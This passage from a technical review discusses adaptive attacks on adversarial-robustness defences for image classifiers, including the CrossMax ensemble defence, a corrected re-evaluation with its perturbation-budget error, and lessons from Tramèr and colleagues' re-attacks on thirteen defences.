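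Fort and Lakshminarayanan also proposed that a model will be robust if its adversarial examples look meaningful to people. When they changed a plain grey image to raise their model's score for a class, the result looked like that class to a person, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces noise.

### How the defence masked its gradients

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the random transformations and CrossMax both caused gradient masking. A plot of the loss around an image was full of tall spikes. Using the same random values in every run removed most of the spikes but left a significant local minimum. Averaging the loss over many runs also smoothed it, apart from small local spikes.

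They also ran the check from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, which tests whether an attack can find adversarial examples in a model guaranteed to have them. The original evaluation's attack passed only 60% of these tests.

CrossMax probably masks gradients because its output depends on very few scores at a time. In the cat-and-dog example, a slight change to the second or third layer's scores leaves both results the same. Backpropagation therefore gives the attacker information about the first layer only, even if fooling the model requires changes in several. When a different layer moves into second place, the gradient abruptly changes direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended something like this, describing a "cat-and-mouse-like setup" in which the decisive layer changes as the attacker works on it.

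Zhang and colleagues got around CrossMax by replacing it with a plain average in a copy of the model. They computed the perturbations on the copy and then tested them on the original. This corresponds to attacking a soft-gaze version of a glimpse model and trying the result on the hard version. They also applied EOT, and later took more steps, averaged up to 100 runs per step and changed the loss. The table shows how the defence's accuracy fell as they added these changes, with $\varepsilon=8/255$ under L∞ throughout:

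| Attack on the released defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps and runs and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with an attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These are averages over ten runs on 100 images, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little, but the overall drop is far larger. Removing CrossMax from the attacker's copy of the model lowered the defence's accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10, and better handling of the randomness probably accounts for much of the remaining fall. Even plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to PGD's larger number of steps.

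The starting point of 61.8% is lower than the published 71.9% because the released code trains a single model rather than combining three. Zhang and colleagues could not test the claims of 78.1% and 51.3% because the larger and adversarially trained versions weren't public.

The meaningful-looking perturbations were weak evidence of robustness. Adversarially trained networks often produce them, but Zhang and colleagues point out that easily fooled models can too. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also produced interpretable perturbations but had low robustness.

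### The error in the first re-attack

The first version of this re-evaluation, titled "Gradient Masking All-at-Once", reported that the defence had almost no robustness, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded its budget.

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its changes within 8/255 but started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up. Fort measured total changes of about 15.8 pixel levels after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. Twenty rounds could reach 160, more than half of the full range of pixel values.

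Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, corrected the attack and added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. The figures in the table above come from this corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that evaluators save the adversarial images and check them with a separate program, which would have caught the mistake.

Fort also tested a larger version of the defence, with votes from all 54 layers, against an attack that stayed within 8/255. He reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, compared with the 13.6% that Zhang and colleagues found for the released model. The larger version may well be somewhat more robust, but its accuracy is still far below the 48% originally claimed. Both sides therefore agree that the defence keeps some robustness and that a proper attack removes much of the robustness AutoAttack had measured.

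They disagree more about what counts as a successful attack. Fort argues that some perturbations within 8/255 change what an image looks like to people. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. The audience classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the model had. If many successful attacks were like this, robust accuracy at 8/255 would understate how well the model agrees with people.

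However, two images and a short list of answers can't show how common the effect is. Zhang and colleagues found recognisable changes in some images from their corrected attack, such as a cat that had become more like a dog, but not in others.

### Lessons from thirteen defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-attacked 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original evaluations had included an adaptive attack, yet with existing techniques they lowered the accuracy of every defence, in most cases to that of an undefended model. A common mistake in those evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

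One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, resembles hard attention inside a network. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs it keeps. The gradient is valid only until that selection changes, which misleads ordinary PGD. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated how the loss changes on average over 20,000 random perturbations around the image. Their method is similar to SPSA with a wide probe, which found the gaze route in the two-patch model.

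With $\varepsilon=8/255$ on CIFAR-10, the new attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The defence had made adversarial training less effective because the attack used in training was too weak. Elsayed and colleagues saw the same danger in a non-differentiable gaze.

A second case shows that EOT is not enough if the attacker optimises the wrong quantity. The defence adds random noise to an image and raises an alarm if the class scores change too much. Its designers had tested PGD with EOT, but PGD makes the model unusually confident in the wrong class, which the defence can detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the scores of the attacked image match those of an unaltered image from another class. Combined with EOT, this attack fooled the classifier every time without raising the alarm.

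Tramèr and colleagues also warn against relying on transfer attacks. These typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Many of the accuracies that Mukherjee and colleagues reported for GFNet and FALcon fall in this range.

Masked gradients can mislead evaluators even on an ordinary network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports attacks on ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. One version of the network kept 16% accuracy under a momentum attack, even with a budget of 255/255, which allows any image. PGD and APGD had the same problem with the usual cross-entropy loss.

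### Where the comparison stops

None of the three image-based defences learns where to look. Their random crops, resizing and jitter don't depend on the content of the image, so the attacker can use EOT without the additional term that a learned gaze policy requires. The network also receives the whole stack of resolutions at once, with no sequence of decisions. The re-evaluations didn't test whether a policy that reacts to what it finds would add robustness that these defences couldn't have had, or would make a model easier to fool.

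Their failure therefore doesn't show that every robustness result for active vision is false. Tramèr and colleagues similarly say that some versions of the techniques used in the 13 defences may improve robustness, but that only a strong adaptive evaluation can establish this. Retinal warping, for instance, still improved robustness at small perturbation budgets under 1,000 steps of PGD with the full gradient, although the gain was much smaller when Shah and Raj tested it with APGD under different conditions.

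These failures count most directly against two arguments for glimpse models: that moving or rescaling a perturbation disrupts it, and that an attacker can hardly fool many versions of an image at once. Both held in the original tests of these defences, but the attacker in those tests had not planned for the transformations or had followed a poor gradient. Neither argument shows that a glimpse model is robust if the model has been tested only against attacks with the same weaknesses.
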